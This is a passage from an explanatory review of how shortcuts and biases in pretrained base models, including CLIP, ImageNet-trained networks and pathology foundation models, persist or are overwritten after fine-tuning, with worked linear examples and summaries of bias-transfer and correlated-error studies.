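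Large general-purpose models can pick up similar cues. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested a model on distinguishing normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the concepts the model relied on most was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Like drains, these show that a doctor was already worried about the patient. The paper identifies this proxy but does not trace it to a particular stage of training.

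### Judging the case by the four conditions

The first condition, that the proxy is in the base model, is met. BiLRP revealed the reliance on text in both CLIP and PubMedCLIP without a downstream classifier, and Hufe and colleagues found it in newer encoders by intervening on those encoders.

Whether CLIP's reliance on text survived adaptation has to be judged separately for each of the two steps. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where most of the researchers work, says in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance from CLIP. That is likely, but PubMedCLIP could also have learned it from the captions in ROCO, and ruling this out would require a model trained on ROCO alone. In the second step the base was frozen, so the text features were certainly still there. Given both the heatmaps and the false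 alarms, the COVID-19 classifier probably used them.

The third condition is competent pursuit of the proxy. Only the truck classifier faced a proper crossed test, and it sometimes followed the logo. It was also capable of the intended task, since it recovered when five feature maps were removed. Shah and colleagues could therefore call this goal misgeneralization under their wide definition, but under the narrower usage it is only a source of wrong labels. Even the wide reading is a little strained, because the classifier still got four out of five pictures right when every picture contained a misleading logo.

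The evidence covers only two classifiers built on CLIP, one for trucks and one for COVID-19. Only the truck test includes the necessary comparison with other base models. BIFOLD calls base models like CLIP a "single point of failure", which fairly describes the classifiers' shared sensitivity to text, but their mistakes differed. One associated a logo with garbage trucks, and the other apparently associated annotations with COVID-19. CLIP supplied the sensitivity to text in both cases, but each classifier learned which class to associate with the text from its own training images.

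## ImageNet biases that survive fine-tuning and biases that are overwritten

Fine-tuning can leave a proxy in place if the proxy never appears in the new training data, because relying on it then causes no errors for training to correct. The COVID-19 classifier's base was frozen, so it could not show how much fine-tuning changes a model's reliance on a proxy. Other researchers have studied this directly as "bias transfer", in which a base model's biases persist in the systems adapted from it. Most early image experiments used base models pretrained on ImageNet.

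### Why the weight on an absent feature never changes

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, begin with a linear model, which scores an input $x$ as the weighted sum $w^\top x$. Suppose that gradient descent is reducing the squared error on a downstream example $x_i$ with the label $y_i$. Up to a constant factor, the gradient is

$$\nabla \ell(w) = (w^\top x_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

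The part in brackets is a single number, the error. Each update therefore adds some multiple of a training example to the weights, and after any number of steps the weights are

$$w_t = w_0 + \sum_i c_i x_i$$

where $w_0$ are the weights inherited from the base model. Now take a direction $v$ that is orthogonal to every downstream example, so that $v^\top x_i = 0$ for all of them. Multiplying both sides by $v$ removes the whole sum and leaves $w_t^\top v = w_0^\top v$. The model is exactly as sensitive to $v$ after fine-tuning as it was before. Logistic loss, the usual choice for classifiers, changes how the error is calculated but not the form of the gradient.

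Fine-tuning a linear model always leaves its weights unchanged in some directions when there are fewer examples than input dimensions. A 224-by-224-pixel colour picture consists of 150,528 numbers, so fine-tuning on 970 such pictures would leave the weights unchanged in at least 149,558 directions.

An invented example with two features shows how a bias can survive fine-tuning. The first feature is +1 for the shape of a dog and −1 for the shape of a cat. The second is 1 if there is a yellow square in the corner and 0 otherwise. A score of +1 means dog and −1 means cat. In pretraining, yellow squares often appeared on pictures of dogs, so the base model has weights of 0.5 for shape and 2 for the square. The downstream pictures contain no squares. An ordinary dog, (1, 0), scores 0.5 when it should score 1, so the error is −0.5 and the gradient is (−0.5, 0). An ordinary cat gives the same gradient.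 Fine-tuning raises the shape weight to 1, which eliminates both errors, but leaves the square's weight at 2 because its gradient is always 0.

| Picture | Features | Score before fine-tuning | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cat | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | −1 |
| Dog with square | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 3 |
| Cat with square | (−1, 1) | 1.5 | 1 |

The adapted model is now perfect on its own data, but a cat with a square gets exactly the score of an ordinary dog.

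Adding squares to equal numbers of dogs and cats would fix this. The cat with a square and the dog with a square both score 2 too high, which gives gradients of 2 × (−1, 1) for the cat and 2 × (1, 1) for the dog. The shape parts cancel and the square parts add up, so training lowers the weight on the square until it reaches zero.

*Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes formally, for linear models, how reliance on a proxy can survive fine-tuning or be overwritten. Fine-tuning on data without the proxy leaves its weight unchanged at every step, while fine-tuning on data in which the proxy has been blended into every class drives its weight to zero. *LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) restates the first result as a lemma and adds the corollary that if a base model relies on one proxy and the downstream data contain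 a different one, the adapted model can end up relying on both. For example, if a base model attends to backgrounds and most of the ducks in the downstream pictures are white, the fine-tuned duck classifier may use both the pond background and the white colour.

Roh and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to recommend films and products, then tested it on 20 changes of conditions, such as later time periods. Under these changes, it did worse than both the base model and a model trained from scratch on the downstream data. The corollary would predict this result, but something other than proxies could also have caused it.

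Two features of ordinary practice weaken the argument. First, training commonly uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the data. The effect on an unused weight can be small. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, 10,000 steps of plain gradient descent would reduce the weight on the square from 2 to about 1.9. Second, deep networks do not keep each feature in a separate weight. An update that improves the recognition of dogs may also strengthen or weaken the response to yellow squares, so only experiments can show what happens to a proxy in a real network.

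### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

Salman and colleagues planted a proxy they could control by adding a yellow square to some of the pictures in ImageNet's 118 dog classes and leaving the labels unchanged. They trained one base model on the modified ImageNet and another on the original, then adapted both to a range of downstream tasks whose training pictures had no squares. Their method borrows from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a trigger in training data to control a model's answers later.

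They measured reliance on the square by the attack success rate,

$$\Pr[\,C(T(x)) \neq y \mid C(x) = y\,]$$

This is the probability that the classifier $C$ misclassifies a picture after $T$ adds the square, given that it classified the picture correctly before. The model with the clean base is an essential comparison, since a square can cause a few errors just by covering part of the picture.

With fixed-feature transfer, the planted base gave a higher attack success rate than the clean one across the downstream tasks. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Salman and colleagues chart most of their results without stating the values, so their text supports claims about the effect's direction better than claims about its size. Nearly all of these experiments used ResNet-18, a fairly small network. Salman and colleagues also ran the basic test with other architectures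 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. After full fine-tuning, these all seemed more resistant to the square than ResNet-18, but with fixed features they all showed the effect.

Putting the square on more of the dog images in pretraining made the base model more sensitive to it, but the sensitivity of the adapted models showed no clear relation to how often the square had appeared. If this holds for natural proxies, a developer can't predict how strongly an adapted model will rely on a proxy by measuring how strongly the base model does.

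The researchers then added the square at random to the downstream training pictures, so that it no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias after full fine-tuning, but did not fully remove it with frozen features. The span argument cannot explain the remaining bias, because the square was now in the data. A better explanation is that a last layer can ignore the square only if the representation keeps it separate from what the task needs. ResNet-18 gives the last layer only 512 numbers, and if the square changes the same numbers that help to identify animals, no choice of weights can remove the square's effect and keep the information about animals.

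### People, faces and tennis balls

Natural proxies are harder to isolate than yellow squares, so Salman and colleagues first created one by choosing which pictures to train on. They trained a model on cats and dogs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, using pictures in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. They then fine-tuned it on 485 cats and 485 dogs, with no people in any picture. The model remained highly sensitive to people under both fixed-feature transfer and full fine-tuning. The span argument describes this situation, since fine-tuning on pictures without people could not penalise the link between people and dogs.

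In the next experiment, the downstream data could do so. The researchers trained two base models to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. One saw 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. The other saw 2,500 of each. They then fine-tuned both on 10,000 new faces, half old and half young. The new faces were all women in one version, 80% women in another, and half women in the third. In every version, and with both methods of adaptation, the model with the skewed base was more sensitive to gender than the model with the balanced base.

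Even full fine-tuning left some of the bias when the set had equal numbers of men and women, though this set should have worked like the random squares. Gender may be harder than a coloured square to separate from the signs of age in a face. The training was also short, at only about 200 updates (20 passes through 10,000 pictures in batches of 1,024). Salman and colleagues did not test whether longer training would have removed the remaining bias.

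Finally, they looked for biases that ordinary ImageNet training produces. A yellow circle makes an ImageNet model more likely to predict "tennis ball", and a pattern of crossed wires makes it more likely to predict "chainlink fence". They adapted such a model to CIFAR-10, which has no class for either object, and laid the circle or the wires over every test picture. The adapted models' predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, both with frozen features and after full fine-tuning. The predictions of models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 stayed spread almost evenly across the classes. A cowboy-hat pattern gave a similar result. The wires also skewed the predictions of models for birds, flowers, food and scenes, and the yellow circle did so for aircraft, birds, scenes and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes.

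These results come closer than the CLIP cases to showing that several systems inherit the same proxy from one base model. The proxy is in the base model, survives adaptation, and affects models for at least seven datasets. The comparison with training from scratch shows that pretraining is responsible, but not that a different pretrained base would have avoided the problem. The yellow-square experiment does compare different pretrained bases.

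As with the classifiers built on CLIP, however, the models' shared sensitivity to the circle does not give them a shared goal. None of the downstream tasks has a "tennis ball" class, so the circle pushes each model towards a class from its own task.

### Flames and collars after clean fine-tuning

Xue and colleagues tested their result about clean data on a larger network, a ResNet-50 that they had trained on ImageNet pictures altered to mislead it. Such training is meant to make models robust, but it can also make them rely more on proxies. The model recognised lighters mainly when they had flames, and Rhodesian ridgebacks (a breed of dog) mainly when they wore collars.

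For the lighters, the researchers used software to filter out pictures likely to contain flames, then fine-tuned the whole network for five epochs on 200 pictures per class. They compared this with a method of their own, called DISPEL, which blends pictures of lighters with flames into pictures from other classes. The other pictures keep their labels, so a flame stops predicting "lighter". They did the same with collars. The accuracies were:

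| | Lighter, no flame | Lighter, flame | Ridgeback, no collar | Ridgeback, collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 13.9% | 76.9% | 27.4% | 70.2% |
| Clean data only | 26.4% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 66.8% |
| Blended data | 30.3% | 61.2% | 38.2% | 72.0% |

The ridgeback results roughly matched the linear prediction. Collars made a difference of 42.8 points before clean fine-tuning and 43.3 points after it. The lighter results did not match it, since their gap shrank from 63.0 points to 17.2, though much of the change came from worse accuracy on lighters with flames. Clean fine-tuning of a real network may or may not reduce reliance on a proxy that is absent from the fine-tuning data, and the linear model does not predict which.

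Blending gave the best accuracy in every column except the one for lighters with flames. For lighters, it left a gap of 30.9 points, larger than the gap with clean data. Which method is better therefore depends on whether a smaller gap or higher accuracy on the harder pictures matters more.

Blending can also make up for missing training examples. Xue and colleagues trained a classifier of toxic comments on data with no harmless comments that mentioned black people. Further training on the available data raised its accuracy on such comments only from 17.9% to 21.8%, while blending the representations of toxic comments that mentioned black people into the harmless ones raised it to 62.8%. But the developer has to know which proxy to blend in. Roh and colleagues try to avoid this requirement by combining the base model with a small model trained from scratch, which cannot have inherited the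 base model's proxies.

### When fine-tuning data overwrite a bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic about fine-tuning. They trained every layer of a ResNet-50 in all their experiments. For one set of tests, they trained a base model, "Gendered", to tell men from women in CelebA, and compared it with three "Control" bases trained to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each base on 1,024 pictures to recognise one of 11 other attributes, and measured the difference in false positive rates between women and men.

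The Gendered base led to more bias than the Control bases for four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), but not for the other seven. In a statistical analysis, inherited bias was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when the attribute was harder to learn than gender.

The difference between the Gendered and Control bases also depended on the number of fine-tuning images, disappearing at around 512 for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes. On small datasets, models trained from scratch were fairer than models fine-tuned from either base, but much less accurate.

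But more data did not always help. In a harder test on MS-COCO, Wang and Russakovsky selected the half of the pictures in which the objects best predicted gender. Increasing the number of these pictures from 1,000 to 10,000 widened the gap between a gendered base and a control. They suspect that the data were so skewed that gender remained a useful cue, in which case the extra pictures would mostly have reinforced the model's reliance on it.

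The paper's best-known result concerns changing the mix of pictures used for fine-tuning. In the initial fine-tuning data, only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes were women. Among the available base models, MoCo, which learns from ImageNet pictures without labels, gave the best accuracy and the most bias. Accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random picture with the attribute above one without it. A negative difference in false positives means there were more for men.

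| Women among people with eye bags | AUC, new pictures | Difference, new pictures | AUC, reweighted | Difference, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Choosing different pictures to move from 20% to 30% cut the bias by 41% without reducing accuracy, which is the basis for the paper's claim that it cut the bias almost in half. Reweighting the existing pictures helped less.

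The eye-bag result measures total bias, though it is often read as a measure of how much *inherited* bias fine-tuning can remove. The fine-tuning pictures were heavily skewed towards men, so some of the 0.46 would have appeared with any base. The tests with the Gendered and Control bases isolate inheritance better because only the base differs between them. The eye-bag result still matters to developers, who can reduce total bias without knowing how much of it came from the base.

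### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Salman and colleagues froze layers of the model, and Wang and Russakovsky suggest that this is why their own conclusion differs. That can only be part of the explanation, because Salman and colleagues also fine-tuned whole networks, and several biases persisted there too.

The content of the downstream data explains more. In the tests with people, yellow circles and wires, the downstream pictures lacked the proxy, so training could not penalise reliance on it. Wang and Russakovsky used faces of both men and women and varied how often gender coincided with the right answer. The following table sorts the main results by what the downstream data contained.

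| Downstream data | Only the last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy absent | Square and people keep their influence | People keep theirs; the square's is weaker |
| Proxy present but uninformative | Square partly removed; gender still matters | Square removed; gender still matters somewhat |
| Proxy present and still predictive | Not compared in these studies | Gender bias is likelier the stronger the correlation and the fewer the pictures |

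The results on gender in the middle row are the main exception to the general pattern. Salman and colleagues found that a bias survived fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced images, whereas Wang and Russakovsky found that the difference between bases had disappeared by about 4,096 images, which were not balanced. The base models may explain these different results. The one that Salman and colleagues used had already learned to use gender to predict age, which was also the downstream task. The Gendered base had learned to recognise gender but had never linked it to eye bags or earrings. An inherited tendency to use a cue for the same task may be harder to overwrite than an inherited ability to recognise the cue. Neither group tested this, and their networks and training settings also differed.

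Both remedies, random squares and rebalanced faces, work only if the developer knows the proxy. Even if a downstream dataset is free of every coincidence its makers thought of, fine-tuning on it can leave the model's reliance on a proxy unchanged because the proxy never appears in the data.

### Vision-language models

Most of these early image experiments used ResNets, and researchers have studied bias transfer more in language models than in vision. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) names Salman and colleagues as the only exception to this focus on language and omits Wang and Russakovsky. It also recommends reducing bias in the base model as an effective way to reduce it downstream.

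The simplest case is a base model used without fine-tuning. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines how such models, including CLIP, search for pictures that match a text, and finds that biases in their representations carry over to the search results. It contrasts this with earlier studies of fine-tuned models, which found a weak or inconsistent link between biases in the representations and biases in the results.

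In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested whether social bias in CLIP models carries over to systems built on them that answer questions about pictures and write captions. They chose ten CLIP models with similar general accuracy but different amounts of bias. They joined each one to the same language model, Phi-3, froze both, and trained only a small connector between them. If bias transfers, the systems built on the more biased CLIP models should be more biased. Across 28 combinations of bias measures and attributes such as gender and skin tone, most rank correlations were weak, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

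Ramos and colleagues explain this by convergence. The connector has to translate every CLIP model's output into a form that the same language model can use, so the systems end up with similar representations whatever they started with. The average similarity between models, on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.940 to 0.994 with this training. The researchers conclude that pretraining bias is then largely irrelevant to downstream bias.

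That conclusion goes too far. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to pass the usual test of significance, so the study could have missed a moderate link. The method also relies on differences between models, so it would find no correlation if all ten CLIP models had the same bias to the same degree and all ten systems inherited it in full. Such a common bias is the most important case for judging whether many systems could share one fault. Convergence is not entirely reassuring either, because systems that share a language model and training data could acquire the same fault from those.

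Bias in the base model is itself hard to measure. Ramos and colleagues compared 29 CLIP models and found that the one with the fourth-lowest gender bias over a whole set of pictures had the highest on pictures with guitars. A base model can therefore look relatively fair in a general test but be unusually biased on the pictures a particular downstream system handles.

### Corner text in a vision transformer

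In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) study printed text on chest X-rays using a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They singled out one of its 144 attention heads, which often attended to the top-left corner, where hospitals print labels. They called an image affected if the head gave the corner more than twice as much attention per unit area as the middle, and 123 of 200 X-rays met this criterion. When they replaced the text with a realistic texture, attention to the lungs rose by about half on average in the affected images and hardly changed in the others.

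They then fine-tuned the model on X-rays. Training only the last two layers left 122 of the 123 images affected, but this is weak evidence because the head is in an earlier layer, which the training did not change. Full fine-tuning, a better test because it also updates the head, left 121 affected. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that labels still help predict the diagnosis in the fine-tuning data, so training does not discourage the head from attending to them. This matches the bottom row of the table of conditions. However, they did not fine-tune on X-rays with uninformative labels, and they used a low learning rate, which might by itself have preserved the head's behaviour.

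Their figures do not support their suggestion that fine-tuning may entrench the behaviour. The total number of affected images rose from 123 to 125, while the average ratio of corner to lung attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2.

Like the heatmaps of the COVID-19 classifier, these attention scores do not show that a diagnosis depends on the text. When the researchers switched off the head in a classifier fine-tuned on other chest X-rays, 5% of its predictions changed, and predictions for the affected images were no more likely to change than the rest. Switching off two more heads as well doubled the number of changed predictions, but those for the affected images were still no more likely to change. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network must carry the same information, but it is at least as likely that the classifier made little use of the text. Erasing the text and checking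 whether the diagnoses change would help decide between these explanations.

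## Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

Microscope slides of tissue, like X-rays, contain signs of where they were made. Laboratories differ in how they preserve, cut and stain tissue, and in the scanners they use. Slides from one hospital therefore tend to share small peculiarities of colour, thickness and sharpness, which researchers call a site signature. This signature is spread over the whole image, unlike the printed labels on X-rays, which sit in one corner where someone could erase them.

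Pathology foundation models are base models pretrained on many scanned tissue slides. A scanned slide can have billions of pixels, so software cuts it into small patches and the base model turns each patch into a representation. Developers then train a classifier on these representations, often with the base frozen. Many groups have separately trained their own base models, so pathology is a good field for testing whether systems that fail together do so because they share a base.

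### Why a hospital can predict a diagnosis

A site signature harms a classifier only if the hospital correlates with the diagnosis in its training data, which it often does. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), one of the largest public collections, has slides from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each TCGA source code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the code is enough to identify the disease. The COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP had a similar problem, since the source of an X-ray nearly determined its label.

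The hospital can also be informative. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) note that hospitals treat different groups of patients, so a patient's cancer risk is probably correlated with the hospital. They doubt that anyone can remove information about the hospital from a finished representation without also removing some biological information.

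### Counting neighbours

De Jong and colleagues introduced a "robustness index" that compares the influence of biology and hospital on a representation. For each patch, they find the 50 patches with the most similar representations. Over all patches, the index is

$$R = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same diagnosis}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same hospital}}$$

PathoROB, a later benchmark from Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, uses a revised index that counts only neighbours matching in exactly one respect:

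$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

Here $SO$ is the number of neighbours with the same diagnosis from another hospital, and $OS$ is the number with another diagnosis from the same hospital. An invented example with two patches and six neighbours each shows the difference:

| Neighbours | Tumour patch, hospital A | Normal patch, hospital B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same diagnosis, same hospital | 3 | 2 | 5 |
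| Same diagnosis, other hospital | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other diagnosis, same hospital | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Other diagnosis, other hospital | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The original index is (5 + 2) / (5 + 4) = 0.78, and the revised one is 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.33. Equal influence from biology and hospital would give 1 on the original index and 0.5 on the revised one, so both indicate that the hospital matters more here. The original index makes the difference look smaller because the five neighbours that match in both respects are in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards 1. There is good reason to leave such neighbours out, because when a neighbour matches in both respects, as many patches from the same slide do, we can't tell whether biology or the hospital made the two patches look alike.

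### How much of the hospital the models encode

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, trained simple classifiers to predict a patch's source from its representation. They tested nine base models and kept each patient's patches together when splitting the data, so that no classifier could rely on recognising a slide from its training set. A linear classifier was almost perfect for every base model on lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals, and over 90% accurate for most of them on lung cancer slides from five sources. Adjusting the colours of all the slides to a common standard, the usual remedy, still left accuracy for most models above 97% on the lymph node slides and above 80% on the lung cancer slides.

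De Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types from five centres. A linear classifier using Phikon-v2's representations identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. Virchow2 was the only model with a robustness index above 1, at 1.2, yet a linear classifier using its representations still identified the centre with 95.7% accuracy and the cancer type with only 78.6%. A good index therefore means that the hospital has less influence on which patches have similar representations, but those representations can still encode the hospital.

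PathoROB extended the tests to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. BIFOLD reports 88–98% accuracy in predicting the hospital from the models' representations. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), scores on the revised index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692).

Someone choosing a base model by these averages alone can miss large differences between kinds of slide. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) give Phikon-v2 an average of 0.469, but its scores were 0.768 and 0.619 on two of PathoROB's datasets and 0.019 on the third, which contains lymph nodes. On the lymph nodes, about 98% of the neighbours that matched in only one respect came from the same hospital.

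### Reversing the hospitals

A representation can encode the hospital without any diagnosis depending on it. Kömen and colleagues therefore tested in their 2024 study whether diagnoses did depend on it, using patches from the two Dutch hospitals, Radboud and Utrecht. They trained linear classifiers to tell tumour from normal tissue on four sets of 30,000 patches. In the first set, half of each hospital's patches were cancerous. The next two sets were increasingly skewed, and in the last one all of Radboud's patches were cancerous and all of Utrecht's were normal. They tested every classifier on the reverse of that last set, with normal patches from Radboud and cancerous ones from Utrecht.

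Accuracy fell from above 90% with balanced training to below 50%, the score expected from guessing, with the most skewed training. For some base models it fell below 20%. A classifier that used only the hospital would score zero, so the classifiers were relying on the hospital more often than on the tissue. Accuracy had already dropped considerably in the third set, even though one in six training patches there contradicted the hospital rule.

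Newer base models such as UNI and Virchow were somewhat more robust on the intermediate sets, even though linear classifiers could generally identify the hospital more accurately from newer models. How easily a classifier can read a proxy from a representation is therefore a poor guide to how heavily a diagnosis will depend on that proxy.

Each slide contributed 2,500 patches, so every training set came from only 12 slides and the test set from four. The researchers repeated the training five times, but on the same slides, so the spread between repetitions understates the uncertainty.

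Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, ran a broader test on whole slides, with six frozen base models and four datasets of skin, breast and lung tissue. They varied how strongly hospital and diagnosis were associated in the training data, measured by Cramér's $V$, which runs from 0 to 1. With equal numbers of slides from each hospital and of each diagnosis, $V$ is the difference between the hospitals' cancer rates, so rates of 75% and 25% give 0.5. The test slides always had a $V$ of 0. Accuracy fell as the training $V$ rose, and the drop was substantial for most combinations of base model and classifier. Two models pretrained on both images and text, CONCH and KEEP, stayed accurate on one of the breast cancer datasets even when $V$ was high.

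Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a statistical correction that estimates each hospital's effect on the representations and subtracts it. It lowered their summary score in 34 of 48 comparisons and raised it in 14.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. It found encouraging robustness in several, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. This fits the ImageNet results, where adding random yellow squares to the downstream data stopped a fine-tuned model from relying on them.

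### Evidence that stains and scanners are responsible

Kömen and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that unknown biological differences between hospitals might explain part of the signature. Two later attempts to repair the base models suggest that much of it has technical causes.

Filiot and colleagues plotted Phikon-v2's representations of lymph node patches from five Dutch hospitals. Patches from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed a single cloud. The other two hospitals each used a different scanner, and their patches formed separate clouds. The researchers then grouped the representations automatically and scored how well the groups matched the hospitals and the presence of cancer, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The scores were 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for cancer. After fine-tuning, they were 0.01 for hospital and 0.67 for cancer, although the fine-tuning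 used no data from these hospitals.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* criticizes Filiot and colleagues for not having described their method by September 2026, and presents a public one. This method uses matching tissue stained with ten recipes and scanned on five scanners. The model is given a patch with one combination of stain and scanner and must pick out the corresponding patch from 900 candidates. The candidates all share a different combination, so only the tissue can identify the right one.

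This training raised PathoROB's index for all seven base models tested:

| Base model | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 |

The training varied only stain and scanner, but afterwards the models grouped patches from unrelated hospitals much more by biology. This would be hard to explain if the hospital signature came mainly from differences between patients. The measured gains may be slightly inflated, because the developers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. Accuracy at distinguishing the biological classes changed by only −0.005 to +0.003 on average.

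### Common descent and common data

The hospital signature is a widespread fault, found in 20 base models, but those models did not necessarily inherit it. Separate teams trained UNI and Virchow, and neither model was built from the other. Both encode the hospital because differences between hospitals are visible in slides, and because self-supervised training (pretraining without labels) encourages a model to capture whatever distinguishes one image from another. All nine models in the 2024 study had the signature, although they ranged from 11 million to 1.1 billion parameters and used several pretraining methods.

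Two downstream systems inherit a fault only if they share it because they are built on the same pretrained weights. If separate base models acquired the fault from similar slides, the cause is common data instead. The distinction affects which fixes would work. Repairing UNI could help every classifier built on UNI but would do nothing for those built on Virchow. Switching from UNI to Virchow would not remove a fault that both models acquired from their data.

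The downstream data are a third factor, as they were for the classifiers built on CLIP. In the reversed-hospital test, the classifiers learned from their training patches to associate Radboud with cancer. If the hospitals had been swapped in those patches, the same base model would have supported the opposite rule. Two clinics could therefore build classifiers on one base model and get opposite mistakes from the same hospital signature.

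Carretero and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a test of common descent, because they trained two types of classifier, ABMIL and TransMIL, on each base. Their summary score, AUCC, is the area under the curve of accuracy against $V$. Averaged over the four datasets, without ComBat, the scores were:

| Base model | ABMIL | TransMIL |
|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| KEEP | 76.5 | 78.8 |
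| Virchow2 | 72.2 | 70.5 |
| UNI2 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| KAIKO | 67.3 | 65.3 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, and changing the base model makes far more difference than changing the classifier. The top two models also had the least hospital-driven representations, and the bottom two had the most. This suggests that a base model partly determines how vulnerable the models built on it will be.

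But AUCC mixes vulnerability with general accuracy. Suppose one classifier scores 90, 88, 84, 75 and 55 at the five levels of $V$, while another scores 80 at every level. The first loses 35 points and the second is unaffected by the hospital, yet their AUCCs are 79.9 and 80. CONCH's lead could therefore come partly from better representations of tissue.

A direct test would hold the downstream data fixed and check whether two classifiers built on the same base misdiagnose the same slides more often than two built on different bases. These pathology studies do not report that comparison. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* measured agreement only between classifiers on different bases, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The values ran from about 0.28 to 0.55, so changing the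 base changes many predictions. However, kappa counts agreement on correct answers as well as on mistakes.

### Failing the same person everywhere

*Picking on the Same Person* measures shared failure directly. Its authors are concerned with "outcome homogenization", as when every employer's screening system rejects the same applicant. For $k$ systems, their measure is

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail a person})}{\Pr(\text{system 1 fails}) \times \cdots \times \Pr(\text{system } k \text{ fails})}$$

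The denominator is the rate at which all the decision-makers would fail the same person if their failures were independent. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of 1,000 applicants. If their errors were independent, one person would be rejected by all three. If 20 people are rejected by all three, $H$ is 20. If the employers use identical systems, they all reject the same 100 people, and $H$ is 100.

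Dividing by the expected rate is meant to separate homogenization from inaccuracy, but does so only partly. Three identical systems that fail half of all applicants have an $H$ of only 4, so comparisons between groups of systems are safest when their error rates are similar. An $H$ above 1 also does not prove that the systems share a component, since some cases are difficult for any system.

Sharing training data reliably increased homogenization on three datasets about people, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, which surprised the researchers. In tests with CLIP for images and RoBERTa for language, systems built on the same model for different tasks did not always fail the same people.

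For both images and language, training only a new last layer consistently produced more homogeneous failures than full fine-tuning. This is expected if a frozen base passes on more of its faults, and it matches the experiments on ImageNet biases. But $H$ does not identify the cause of a failure, so the result cannot show that the systems shared a particular proxy.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

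In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes on a much larger scale. They took 349 language models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same answer when both were wrong.

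On the Hugging Face questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, the figures were about 60% and 33%. Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even unrelated models may choose the same one. A mistake in the answer key would also make two accurate models appear to share an error.

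Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which characteristics were associated with higher agreement. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Together these equal about half of the 30-point gap between observed and random agreement, and most of the gap remains even for pairs that share neither. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

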